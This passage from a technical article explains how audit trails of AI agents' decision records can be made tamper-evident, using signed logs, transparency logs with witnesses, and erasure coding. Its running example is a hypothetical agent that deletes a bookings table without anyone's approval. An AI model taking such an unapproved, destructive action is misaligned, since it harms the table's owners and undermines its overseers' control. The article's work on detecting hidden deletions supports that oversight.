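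Zhao and colleagues assume that the auditor and the host share a secret at the start, and that the host periodically sends its logs to a trusted machine. They also assume that nobody can recover an overwritten key, and that the intruder cannot read the kernel's secrets before gaining full control. Under these conditions, they prove that any change to the earlier entries will be detected unless the intruder can break the underlying cryptography.

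After each entry, Nitro derives the next state, the next key and a mask from its current secret state. It adds the entry's tag to the aggregate by exclusive-or and overwrites the old state and key. Every so often it stores a copy of the aggregate, encrypted with the mask. An intruder who finds this copy cannot decrypt it, because the state that produced the mask no longer exists. The auditor can recompute every state from the initial secret and check each stored copy.

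Suppose that in the example run Nitro stores an encrypted aggregate after every second record, and an intruder who takes over after r8 edits r5. The aggregates stored after r2 and r4 still match the records, but the one stored after r6 doesn't. The auditor can rely on r1 to r4 and knows that something is wrong with r5 or r6. With QuickLog2, the auditor would know only that the trail had changed. But if the intruder also edits r1, none of the aggregates will match. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining Nitro with storage that can't be overwritten, so that most of the earlier entries survive.

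Much of Nitro's engineering aims to make it fast. It runs as an eBPF program, a small program that Linux checks for safety and then runs inside the kernel, so operators don't need to modify the kernel. Each processor core signs its own entries with its own key, and the cores don't have to wait for one another. Nitro also encodes entries compactly. In a simulation of a mail server, its entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd.

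Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and repeated each experiment 30 times. Seven stress tests included the mail server simulation, repeated reading and writing of files, and compiling the Linux kernel. Other tests used everyday software such as Firefox, the web server Nginx and the database Redis. They compared the extra processor time that logging required and report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better in the everyday ones, than existing systems that protect their logs. Nitro's overhead was similar to or lower than that of eAudit, a fast logger with no cryptographic protection.

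The systems also differed greatly in how many entries they lost under heavy load:

| System | Protection | Mail server | Reading and writing | Compiling the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Aggregate tag | 93.9% lost | 98.0% lost | 30.9% lost |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Aggregate tag, some encrypted copies | 35.7% lost | 52.1% lost | 9.8% lost |
| eAudit | None | 1.9% lost | 4.9% lost | 0% lost |
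| Nitro | Aggregate tag, some encrypted copies | 0.4% lost | 2.2% lost | 0% lost |

The paper's introduction attributes losses of 31% to 98% to "other logging systems", but in the detailed results that is the range for QuickLog2 alone. The unmodified eAudit never lost more than 4.9%, and KennyLoggings was not benchmarked. The most informative comparison is with the modified eAudit, which uses the same cryptography as Nitro and still loses up to half of its entries. Most of Nitro's advantage therefore comes from signing on separate cores and better buffering.

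Zhao and colleagues also simulated two attacks, 20 times each. One was a privilege-escalation exploit whose log they cut off at a random point, and the other came from a public dataset of a Firefox break-in. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries. For these tests, Nitro stored an encrypted tag after every entry, which makes a change easier to locate than in its normal configuration.

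A variant called Nitro-R discards repeated entries before signing them, which removed 88% of redundant entries in the stress tests and about half in the everyday ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version where integrity matters more. That seems right for an audit trail, since an auditor can't use a tag to detect an entry the recorder discarded before signing.

### How much the benchmarks matter for agents

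When Mishra and Sekar ran KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, the two systems added 2,000% to 3,000% to the running time of demanding programs on eight cores. The original papers had reported about 10%. The results can both be right, because Mishra and Sekar got similar figures to the papers when they used the same, much lighter workloads. One of QuickLog2's original tests produced about 4,000 log entries per second, while Mishra and Sekar's tests produced hundreds of thousands.

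Few agents take more than a handful of steps per second, so even the slower systems would probably be fast enough for decision records. Speed matters more if the operator also logs system calls, which can provide a second account of what the agent ran. An agent that compiles software or searches a large disk can easily make enough system calls to overload a logger.

A loss of 0.4% is very low for a logger, but it could still cause frequent false alarms. If the logger signs an entry and then drops it, the aggregate tag no longer matches, and the auditor sees what looks like tampering. If it drops the entry before signing it, the remaining entries pass every check. Mishra and Sekar point out that in earlier schemes, the auditor can't verify any entries after a lost one, and that Nitro doesn't solve this. Their system, WinSeal, derives each key from the entry's sequence number, so the auditor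 can skip a missing entry and continue.

WinSeal also sends entries to a secure server, typically within 5 milliseconds, less time than the fastest exploit took. Its overhead is 15%, compared with about 6% for Nitro, but Mishra and Sekar estimate that Nitro leaves its entries exposed to deletion for a thousand times longer. Sekar also helped develop eAudit, so neither team is a neutral judge of the other's work. The teams disagree mainly about priorities. Nitro's designers accept that an intruder may delete recent entries, as long as the auditor finds out, while WinSeal's designers want the entries to survive as well.

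If the log entries don't survive, the tags can't restore them, and Mishra and Sekar note that investigators may then have to treat everything on the host as compromised. They see deterrence as the main benefit of detection, since an intruder may prefer to leave a trace that somebody might overlook rather than tamper with the log and be certain to set off an alarm.

### Who can check the tags

Every system in these benchmarks that produces tags uses symmetric keys, so an auditor who can check a tag could also have made it. With evolving keys, anyone who has k(1) can compute every later key and write an entirely different run with valid tags. This doesn't matter to an operator that only wants to know whether an intruder changed its logs, but the tags can't settle a dispute between the operator and someone else.

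Public-key signatures let outsiders check the trail without being able to forge it. Holt and Seamons (2005) used them in *Logcrypt* to extend forward integrity. Ma and Tsudik point out that Logcrypt is still open to truncation, and they offer a signature-based version of their aggregate tag. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the fastest of the three signature schemes they tested took 5.55 milliseconds to sign a record and update the key. Verifying 10,000 records took 21 seconds. Signing at that speed would be far too slow for logging system calls, but it would barely slow an agent that writes one decision record per second.

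A dishonest operator can still get around the signatures by keeping a copy of the first private key instead of erasing it, then later signing a version of the run without r5. Only a hash or copy of the original run held outside the operator's control would expose the substitution.

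## How do transparency logs prove that nothing was removed?

Suppose a custodian holds h(8), the last hash of the original chain, and the operator wants to prove to an auditor that r5 is in that chain. The operator has to provide h(4) and every record from r5 to r8, because the auditor can reach h(8) only by recomputing all the hashes in between. In a log of millions of records, checking a single record could require downloading much of the log.

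A transparency log arranges the hashes of its records in a tree. The log's operator regularly publishes a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and top hash, and provides two kinds of short proof on request. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains an earlier one unchanged. The best-known transparency logs hold website certificates. Browsers have relied on these logs for years, so there is plenty of evidence about how they fail.

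### A tree over eight records

In a Merkle tree, each hash above the bottom row covers the two hashes below it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for building one, using the same prefixes as the original standard from 2013. The log hashes each record with a zero byte in front of it, and each pair of hashes with a byte of value one in front:

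n(5) = H(0x00 ‖ r5)

n(5–6) = H(0x01 ‖ n(5) ‖ n(6))

For the eight records of the example run, the tree looks like this:

```
                  n(1–8)
              /            \
        n(1–4)              n(5–8)
       /      \            /      \
   n(1–2)    n(3–4)    n(5–6)    n(7–8)
   /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
 n(1) n(2) n(3) n(4) n(5) n(6) n(7) n(8)
```

The top hash, n(1–8), is the root. Like h(8) in the chain, these 32 bytes cover all eight records.

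The prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. Without them, the 64 bytes of n(5) ‖ n(6) would have the same hash whether the auditor treated them as a pair of hashes or as a record. An operator could then present four meaningless 64-byte strings as the records and still produce the correct root.

To prove that r5 is in the log, the operator sends r5 and three hashes: n(6), n(7–8) and n(1–4). The auditor computes n(5) from r5 and works upwards:

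n(5–6) = H(0x01 ‖ n(5) ‖ n(6))

n(5–8) = H(0x01 ‖ n(5–6) ‖ n(7–8))

n(1–8) = H(0x01 ‖ n(1–4) ‖ n(5–8))

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, r5 is the fifth record in the log. The three hashes take 96 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds one more hash, so a proof for one record in a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't see the other records. A random string in each record, as in a commitment, keeps the hashes from revealing contents that are easy to guess.

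### From six records to eight

Suppose the auditor received a checkpoint after r6 and another after r8. When the number of records isn't a power of two, the left side of the tree takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the total. With six records, r1 to r4 are on the left and r5 and r6 are on the right. The consistency proof again consists of three hashes: n(5–6), n(7–8) and n(1–4). The auditor uses two of them to recompute the old root:

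n(1–6) = H(0x01 ‖ n(1–4) ‖ n(5–6))

All three give the new root:

n(1–8) = H(0x01 ‖ n(1–4) ‖ H(0x01 ‖ n(5–6) ‖ n(7–8)))

If both results match the checkpoints, the first six records are the same in both versions.

Suppose the operator deletes r5 after the first checkpoint and builds a new tree from the other seven records. Record r6 moves into fifth place and r7 into sixth. The operator needs a value of n(5–6) that fits both roots, but the old root fixes it as the hash covering the original r5 and r6. To produce the proof, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash. The operator can't truncate the log either, because a log of four records can't be a later version of a log of six.

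An operator can still pass this test after deleting the text of r5, because computing a consistency proof requires only the hashes. As long as it keeps n(5), it can answer such requests correctly forever. Nobody discovers the loss until someone asks for r5 itself, so an auditor who cares about the contents has to request records as well as proofs.

### Proofs that nobody requests

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a nearly identical tree for a log whose operator might be dishonest from the start. The design relies on clients to be honest while they submit records, but not afterward, and it needs at least one incorruptible auditor.

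Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on four million log entries from 13 servers in their department, which they replayed 20 times to make a log of 80 million. An inclusion proof for a randomly chosen entry was about 3 KB. A hash chain would have required an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB. On a single processor core, the prototype added 1,750 entries per second, while the real servers had produced about ten per second. Signing a new checkpoint for every entry took 83% of the processing time, and they calculate that the prototype could add 10,500 entries per second if another processor did the signing.

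The prototype generated 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent entries, which were still in memory. For entries scattered across the whole log, it generated only 32 per second because it had to fetch data from all over the disk. The slower rate would affect an investigator who wanted proofs for thousands of old records, but generating them would still take only minutes.

Efficient proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can tamper with the records it covers, so the log is no longer tamper-evident. They want clients to pass each checkpoint to auditors as soon as it arrives. At least one honest auditor should check each checkpoint, but not every auditor has to.

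They also suggest checking a random selection of checkpoints, which makes regular tampering very likely to be detected. This works less well when the operator wants to remove only one record. If the auditors check one checkpoint in ten, an operator that rolls back the log immediately after r5 leaves a single checkpoint that contradicts the new version, so it has a 90% chance of going undetected. If it did this 50 times, its chance of going undetected every time would be about 0.5%.

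### How Certificate Transparency works

A certificate ties a website's name to a public key, which lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser normally accepts a certificate for any website from any authority it trusts. In 2011 intruders compromised an authority called DigiNotar, which then issued malicious certificates. Engineers at Google began work on a public record of certificates that same year. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out their standard, which has become the most widely used application of transparency logs.

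A new certificate goes through five steps:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed period, usually 24 hours in the original design.
3. The authority puts the promises into the final certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects the certificate if it has too few promises from approved logs.
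4. Each log adds the certificate to its tree and publishes a new checkpoint.
5. Monitors download the new entries, recompute the root and compare it with the checkpoint. They also look for certificates that the owner of a website didn't request.

The permitted delay means that authorities don't have to wait for the logs to update their trees, but it also gives an attacker some time. A log may serve a checkpoint that is up to 24 hours old, so Laurie and colleagues warn in the revised standard that somebody could use a bad certificate for twice the permitted delay before anyone can find it in the log. The logs also don't prevent authorities from issuing bad certificates, so someone has to notice the certificate and get the authority to revoke it.

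Someone also has to check that the logs include the certificates they promised to include. A browser could ask the log for an inclusion proof for each certificate it saw, but that would reveal to the log's operator which websites the user was visiting. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy* reports that Chrome began auditing these promises in March 2021. Until then, Google had partly addressed the problem by requiring one promise to come from a log it ran. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced this rule with a requirement for promises from at least two different operators.

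Browser enforcement gives authorities a strong reason to take part. Chrome has required promises for all new certificates since 2018, and desktop Firefox has done so since February 2025. Chrome has also tightened its rules for authorities, requiring them to start logging all their preliminary and final certificates by 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert (2026), itself a large authority.

### Two versions of one log

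A consistency proof compares two checkpoints, but an auditor can't tell from it whether other auditors have received the same ones. Suppose the operator in the example shows its insurer a log of eight records and a regulator a log without r5. Both logs are proper trees with valid signatures. As long as the insurer and the regulator each see only their own version, every proof they receive will be correct.

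This is a split view, and the insurer and the regulator can expose it by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints with the same log size but different roots prove to anyone that the operator cheated. If the sizes differ, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two, which it won't be able to produce. Computer scientists call this exchange of checkpoints gossip. Laurie and colleagues leave it out of their standard as a subject for further research, and they acknowledge that everyone has to treat each log as a trusted third party until such a mechanism exists.

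A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When it receives a new checkpoint, it asks for a proof that the new one is consistent with the old one, and signs only if the proof is correct. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to establish that a log only grows, but that detecting split views takes several. An auditor can therefore require signatures from at least N of M witnesses.

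The number of signatures an auditor requires, N, determines how many dishonest witnesses an operator needs to get two auditors to accept conflicting checkpoints. Each checkpoint needs N signatures, so if there are M witnesses, at least 2N − M of them must sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If auditors require 10 signatures from 15 witnesses, the operator needs five dishonest witnesses. If they require only seven, the operator needs none, because it can show one version of the log to seven honest witnesses and the other version to another seven.

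Witnesses see only the log's size, its root and the hashes in the proof, so an operator could use them without disclosing what its agents do. But this also means a witness will sign a checkpoint for a log full of false records. transparency.dev gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate.

Witness networks are much less mature than certificate logs. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, which trusted custodians around the world keep running. But a single team operates the network, and the article says that more independent organisations need to join, as some were preparing to do in 2026. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness, a staging witness (for trying out software before its public release) and a production witness that is still under construction. IPng has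 tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs, so capacity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users of its own staging witness are fairly likely to run into bugs.

Software for checking the signatures is also available. Sigsum, a transparency log system, lets each verifier set a policy that names the logs and witnesses it trusts and the number of signatures it requires (Glasklar Teknik, *Named policies for Sigsum*). An auditor of agent records would need a similar policy and would have to choose it independently of the operator.

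### One wrong bit

On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The monitor had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that didn't match the log's checkpoint. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was missing from the tree. He flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until he found a version that was in the tree, which showed that a single bit was wrong, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

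DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It couldn't change the entry to match the wrong hash, because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. It couldn't correct the hash either, because it had already signed a checkpoint that depended on it. The methods that prevent a dishonest operator from rewriting history also kept DigiCert from fixing an honest mistake. A single flipped bit caused the same failure in DigiCert's Nessie 2024 log in May 2023.

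When an error affects only the stored copy of an entry, the operator can often correct it. *Handing random bitflips*, a discussion among developers of log software, treats an error as recoverable if it occurs after the software has computed the entry's hash, because the tree then still commits to the correct version. Andrew Ayer noted in reporting the Yeti problem that the operator of an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, was able to correct the entries it served so that they matched its checkpoints. In March 2022 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs. According to its incident report, *Oak 2022* (2022), engineers retrieved the correct data for all 370 from a mirror that Google kept.

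The Yeti episode is also good evidence that monitoring works, at least for detecting corruption. Google's Chrome team and another user of Ayer's software had noticed the problem too. Web users were unaffected because browsers require promises from several logs, and a certificate remains valid when one of those logs fails. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures that also did not harm users.

### A stolen key, perhaps

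In May 2020 an intruder exploited a flaw in Salt, the software DigiCert used to manage the servers for its CT2 log. In *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) told the Certificate Transparency policy mailing list that the intruder could have obtained the log's signing key. Rowley thought this unlikely, since the intruder was running other services on the machines and didn't seem to know the key was there. But DigiCert had no proof that the key was safe, so it assumed the key was compromised and stopped adding to the log. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) says the company's three other logs ran on completely separate systems.

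An intruder with the key could have signed promises for certificates that never entered the log, or checkpoints for a different version of the log. Monitors that already held copies of the log and its checkpoints could still have shown what the log contained before the break-in. Rowley identified the last checkpoint DigiCert trusted and advised browsers to distrust all promises made after it.

Chrome retired the log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explains that Chrome treats almost every log incident as if it were intentional because it can't distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour. Chrome still counted promises dated up to the start of 4 May towards the number a certificate needs, even though the break-in had happened on 2 May. O'Brien argues that an earlier cutoff would have broken certificates that followed the rules without protecting anyone,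 because each certificate also needed a promise from a log that was still in good standing.

This policy depends on having many logs. An operator that keeps its agents' records in a single log can't retire it as easily, and may be tempted to give itself the benefit of the doubt.

### The move to tiles

Monitors are useful only if they can keep up with the logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, writes that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Its older logs kept their entries in large databases, which monitors could overload by trying to read a whole log. Log operators responded by limiting requests, so monitors had to read the entries slowly, which delayed the discovery of bad certificates. Several important logs also failed to include certificates within the promised 24 hours.

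In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a simpler design, in which the log publishes its tree as files called tiles. Each full tile contains 256 hashes or 256 entries. Because full tiles never change, ordinary web servers can store and deliver copies, and the log doesn't have to compute a separate answer for each request. A monitor can calculate the proofs it needs from the tiles.

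The new logs also give each submitted certificate a place in the tree before they return a promise, and the promise includes that position. Publication can follow slightly later, and *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) allows a delay of up to one minute. A missing record can therefore be caught much sooner than if the log had a day to publish it.

DeBlasio warned that during the transition, a monitor that couldn't read tiles might miss some certificates, so Chrome initially required each certificate to have at least one promise from an old-style log. By November 2025, Chrome had accepted tile-based logs from three operators, and the people running many major monitors said their monitors could read them. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping the requirement. By then, Let's Encrypt had scheduled its last old-style logs to close at the end of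 February 2026.

Merklemap's *Static Certificate Transparency* objects to the new design because a client can no longer send a log a hash and get back a proof that it is in the tree. Merklemap, which runs a log and a monitor, also accuses Google of using Chrome's dominance to bypass the usual standards process. The technical complaint is less serious for a client that holds a promise, since the promise contains the entry's position, which the client can use to find the right tiles.

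Logs that use tiles can still fail. IPng retired part of a new log on 8 September 2025, 15 days after starting it, because a software bug had put incorrect data into the tree. DigiCert's older logs also kept failing. DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, and Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, announced the retirement of logs with unrecoverable errors. In August 2026, a tile-based log called Tuscolo rejected most submissions for half an hour when traffic rose. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, reports that it lost none of the submissions it had accepted and included them all within 60 seconds.

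Chrome runs its own monitor to catch such problems. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time checks on whether logs are available, contain the certificates their operators promised to include, and have consistent trees. Security engineers take turns handling the alerts and try to respond within 24 hours. Few agent operators have an outside party monitoring their logs in a comparable way.

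### Would anyone read an agent's log?

Certificates are public, so anyone can download a certificate log and look for problems, but decision records are usually confidential. An operator could publish its checkpoints and keep the records private. Witnesses could still check that the log only grows, but only the operator and any auditors it gave access to could judge whether the records made sense.

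The operator can't add its records to the existing certificate logs either, because those logs accept only certificates from trusted authorities. Ayer told a reader that without this restriction, someone could generate an unlimited number of certificates and fill the logs with spam. Agent records would need their own logs, with separate rules on who may write to them.

A bigger difference is that nothing rejects an agent's unlogged actions. If an authority doesn't log a certificate, browsers reject it and the website's owner complains. But if an agent deletes the bookings table without logging the deletion, the table is still gone. Some other system would have to do the browser's job. For example, a database server could refuse to delete a table unless the command came with a signed promise from an approved log to record it.

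This would be practical with the new logs, which can return a promise within seconds, but it would make the agent dependent on the log. During an incident like Tuscolo's, the server would have to reject most deletions for half an hour, and the operator might want to switch off the check. If the operator also runs the database server, nobody can stop it. A bank or cloud provider that received requests from the agent would be a more credible enforcer, because it could require the promise even if the operator objected.

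Browser makers are now tying certificates more closely to the logs. In a Merkle Tree Certificate, an inclusion proof and signatures on the log are part of the certificate, so an authority can't issue a valid one without logging it. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects these certificates in production by roughly the end of 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that Chrome is working with authorities to make them available very early in 2027, and that most other major browsers have announced support. An approval for an agent could likewise take effect only once it was in the log, though this wouldn't help with actions such as r5 if the server never requested an approval.

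Certificate Transparency also relies on readers who know what to look for. The owner of a website knows which certificates it requested and has an interest in finding any others. More generally, according to transparency.dev, someone who can judge whether an entry is authentic must eventually check the log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* uses a transparency log for a service that looks up people's public keys. The operator can't substitute a key without leaving an entry in the log, and the key's owner can recognise the wrong one.

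The person responsible for the bookings table is probably the best-placed reader for r5. They would know nobody had agreed to delete the table, but they wouldn't want to read thousands of records about free disk space, and might have no right to see the rest of the run. The operator could send them a selection of records, but they would then need to know it was complete.

Crosby and Wallach's design can provide this. When the recorder writes a record, it adds a flag if the record concerns the bookings table. Each hash in the tree carries a flag if either of the two below it does, and the hashes further up cover the flags as well. In the example run, r4 and r5 have the flag, since the agent tried to copy the table in r4 and deleted it in r5. The operator sends these two records with the hashes n(1–2), n(3), n(6) and n(7–8), all of them unflagged. If it tries to leave out r5 by presenting n(5)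 as unflagged, the root no longer matches. (The same method can show that a log has deleted only records it had permission to delete.)

The proof depends on correct flags. Crosby and Wallach assume that clients label their records correctly when they submit them, but a compromised recorder could leave the flag off r5. Even with correct flags, somebody has to tell the table's owner that the log exists and give them time to check it. A website owner can pay a monitoring company to check, but a company that monitored agent records would need access to private data and some idea of what each agent was allowed to do.

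The certificate system can also tolerate the occasional loss of a log. Authorities submit each certificate to several logs, and mirrors and monitors keep copies of the entries. Certificates also expire, and Ristić notes that from March 2029 none will last longer than 47 days. An authority can issue a new certificate and log it elsewhere, but if an operator loses its only copy of r5, nobody can replace it.

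## How can redundant coding expose and repair a partial deletion?

An erasure code can protect r5 without giving each custodian a complete copy. It turns k pieces of data into n fragments so that a sufficient subset, often any k of them, restores the data. In the best-known type, which Reed and Solomon published in 1960, the data define a curve and the fragments are points on it.

### Four points on a line

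Suppose r5 contains the two numbers 3 and 5. The recorder uses them to define a line:

f(x) = 3 + 5x (modulo 11)

Modulo 11 means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts, so 13 becomes 2. This keeps every value between 0 and 10. Four custodians each receive one point on the line:

| Custodian | Calculation | Fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 + 15 = 18 | 7 |
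| 4 | 3 + 20 = 23 | 1 |

Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can restore the data. For example, custodians 1 and 2 hold 8 and 2. The slope is 2 − 8 = −6, which equals 5 modulo 11, and the intercept is f(0) = 8 − 5 = 3. The original numbers were therefore 3 and 5.

Suppose somebody changes custodian 3's fragment from 7 to 9. An auditor who asks only custodians 2 and 3 will get the wrong data without any warning, because any two points lie on a line. If the auditor also asks custodian 1, the error shows, because the line through 8 and 2 should reach 7 at the third point and custodian 3 reports 9. But the auditor can't tell which fragment is wrong, since the three would also lie on a line if custodian 2 held 3 instead of 2.

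With all four fragments, the auditor can find the error. The values are now 8, 2, 9 and 1, and the only line that passes through three of them is 3 + 5x, so the auditor can conclude that custodian 3's value should be 7.

This works if at most one fragment is wrong. If custodians 3 and 4 collude, they can report 9 and 4, which lie on the line 2 + 6x along with custodian 1's genuine value of 8. The auditor would then restore the wrong data and blame custodian 2, who is honest.

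For k pieces of data, the line becomes a polynomial with k coefficients, and any k points determine it. A code with n fragments can restore the data when up to n − k fragments are missing, but it can correct only half as many altered fragments, because the auditor must first work out which were altered. For a longer record, the recorder repeats the calculation for each group of k numbers. With k = 2 and n = 4, each custodian stores half the original amount of data, so the four together store twice that amount. Full copies would take three times the original space to survive the loss of any two custodians.

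### Another line is just as valid

Suppose the operator controls all four custodians, and in r5 the number 5 means an empty approval field and 6 means an engineer's approval. The operator can replace the fragments with 9, 4, 10 and 5, which lie on the line 3 + 6x. Any two fragments then yield the same record, which shows an engineer's approval. The code can detect fragments that are inconsistent with each other, but it can't detect a forgery that replaces all of them consistently.

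A Merkle root over the four fragments prevents this if an outside party holds the root. Each custodian keeps an inclusion proof with its fragment, and the proof fails if custodian 1 later presents 9 instead of 8.

The root also makes repair easier because an auditor can check each fragment against it separately, discard the wrong ones and treat them as missing. Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008), in *Robust Remote Data Checking*, describe this as converting an error into an erasure. Custodians 3 and 4 can no longer outvote custodian 2, because the auditor rejects both altered fragments and restores the data from the other two.

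| Damage to the four fragments | Code alone | Code with an outside root |
|---|---|---|
| Two missing | Restored | Restored |
| One altered | Restored | Restored |
| Two altered | Noticed, unless the false values fit another line | Restored |
| Three altered | May go unnoticed | Noticed but not restored |
| All replaced with points on another line | Unnoticed | Noticed but not restored |

### Why coding strengthens spot checks

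An operator can lose or delete fragments long before anyone needs them. Curtmola and colleagues point out that a storage provider may hide a loss to protect its reputation, or discard data that customers rarely read so it can sell the space again. Audit trails are a good example of such data. An auditor could check for losses by regularly downloading everything, but a spot check, which requests a few randomly chosen blocks, transfers much less data.

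Spot checks are likely to miss small deletions. If one of 10,000 uncoded blocks is missing, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. An auditor would have to check 9,500 blocks for a 95% chance.

Now suppose the recorder codes the 10,000 blocks into 20,000, so that any 10,000 of them restore everything. To destroy r5, an operator has to destroy at least 10,001 blocks, because any fewer would leave enough to restore it. Each random check has a slightly better than even chance of hitting a missing block. The chance that 20 checks all miss the deletion is less than (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

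If the operator deletes only 1,000 of the 20,000 blocks, 20 checks still miss the deletion about 36% of the time. The other 19,000 blocks are more than enough to restore the trail, so the deletion does little harm. A deletion large enough to prevent repair would be easy to detect.

The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict the samples and that the auditor can authenticate the answers. If the operator knew which 20 blocks the auditor would request, it could keep those and delete the rest. It could also make up the answers if the auditor had no way to check them. An inclusion proof for each block lets the auditor do so, provided that the auditor has the correct root.

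### Hiding which blocks belong together

A single Reed–Solomon code over a very large file is slow to compute, so designers usually divide the file into groups and code each one separately. An attacker who knows which blocks form a group can then again destroy data by deleting too few blocks for random checks to detect reliably. In one of Curtmola and colleagues' configurations, each group has 128 data blocks and 12 check blocks, which hold the redundancy. A file of 140,000 blocks would have 1,000 such groups. Deleting any 13 blocks from one group makes some of its data unrecoverable, and 1,137 random checks would miss a deletion that small about 90% of the time.

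Shuffling the blocks with a secret key and encrypting them prevents an attacker from telling which ones belong to the same group. An attacker who deletes 1% of the blocks at random will remove an average of 1.4 from each group, and the group's 12 check blocks can easily repair that loss. The 1,137 checks would also catch such a deletion about 99.999% of the time. Curtmola and colleagues simulated attacks of different sizes, running a million trials of each, and found that the chance of damaging the file without detection was always below 0.00001.

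A variant of the scheme leaves the original data in order. The data owner forms the groups according to a secret shuffled order, but moves and encrypts only the check blocks. This gives the attacker a little more information about the layout, but it made almost no difference in the simulations. The variant would suit an audit trail, since an investigator usually wants to read a run from beginning to end.

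### Proofs of retrievability

*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) combines coding, shuffling and spot checks in what it calls a proof of retrievability. The proof convinces a verifier that an archive can return an entire file, although the verifier downloads only a tiny part. The verifier can't just ask for the file's hash, because the archive could have stored the hash and deleted the file. Juels and Kaliski consider a hash with a new secret key for each check, but the archive would then have to read the whole file every time.

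Their main design takes four steps to prepare a file:

1. The owner divides it into groups and adds check blocks to each.
2. The owner encrypts every block.
3. The owner adds sentinels, which are random-looking blocks computed from a secret key.
4. The owner shuffles all the blocks in a secret order and sends them to the archive.

To check the file, the verifier names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values. The archive can't distinguish sentinels from encrypted data, so if it has deleted a fifth of the file, it has probably deleted about a fifth of the sentinels too. The sentinels contain no information about the file, so the check works only because the archive doesn't know which blocks are sentinels.

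Juels and Kaliski give the example of a 2-gigabyte file. Coding turns every 223 blocks into 255, and the owner adds a million sentinels, so the file grows by about 15%. Each challenge uses 1,000 sentinels, which allows one challenge a day for almost three years. If the archive has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks, the chance that the owner can't restore the file is less than 1 in 200,000. A single challenge detects the corruption at least 71.3% of the time, and the chance that 12 challenges all miss it is less than 1 in a million.

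The 71.3% figure is deliberately cautious because it allows for an archive that still returns each corrupted block correctly up to three-quarters of the time. If the archive had instead deleted 0.5% of the blocks, one challenge would detect the loss about 99.3% of the time.

The verifier can use each sentinel only once, because the challenge reveals its position to the archive. Juels and Kaliski describe a variant that attaches short authentication codes to small segments of the file. It allows unlimited checks and would increase the expansion in the example from 15% to 16.5%. Both versions are for finished files, so they are awkward to use on a trail that is still growing. An archive can also pass every check and then refuse to hand over the file.

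The verifier doesn't need the decryption key, so an auditor could confirm that confidential decision records have been archived without reading them. Juels and Kaliski give the example of a lawyer who wants to confirm that the other side in a dispute has archived certain documents, without yet learning what they say.

However, the scheme assumes that whoever prepares the file is honest. With an audit trail, that would normally be the operator. A dishonest operator that also ran the archive could use the secret key to compute all the sentinels, delete the trail and still pass every challenge. To prevent this, the auditor could choose random blocks and check them against an outside Merkle root. But the operator would still know the groups, and could delete 13 blocks from one of them. Keeping the layout secret is a good defence against an outside archive or an intruder, but not against the party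 that created it.

### Servers compromised one after another

In *HAIL*, Bowers, Juels and Oprea (2009) spread a file over several servers and check it regularly to decide when to repair it. They assume an attacker can control only a limited number of servers at once but may eventually compromise them all. After each period, the operator restores the servers' software to a clean state, but any damage to the stored data remains.

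An attacker of this kind can defeat ordinary comparison between servers. Suppose somebody breaks into one of the four custodians each month and gradually moves their fragments from the line 3 + 5x to 3 + 6x:

| After month | Fragments | What a comparison of all four would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 2, 7, 1 | Custodian 1 is wrong |
| 2 | 9, 4, 7, 1 | Something is wrong, but no three fragments agree |
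| 3 | 9, 4, 10, 1 | Custodian 4 is wrong |
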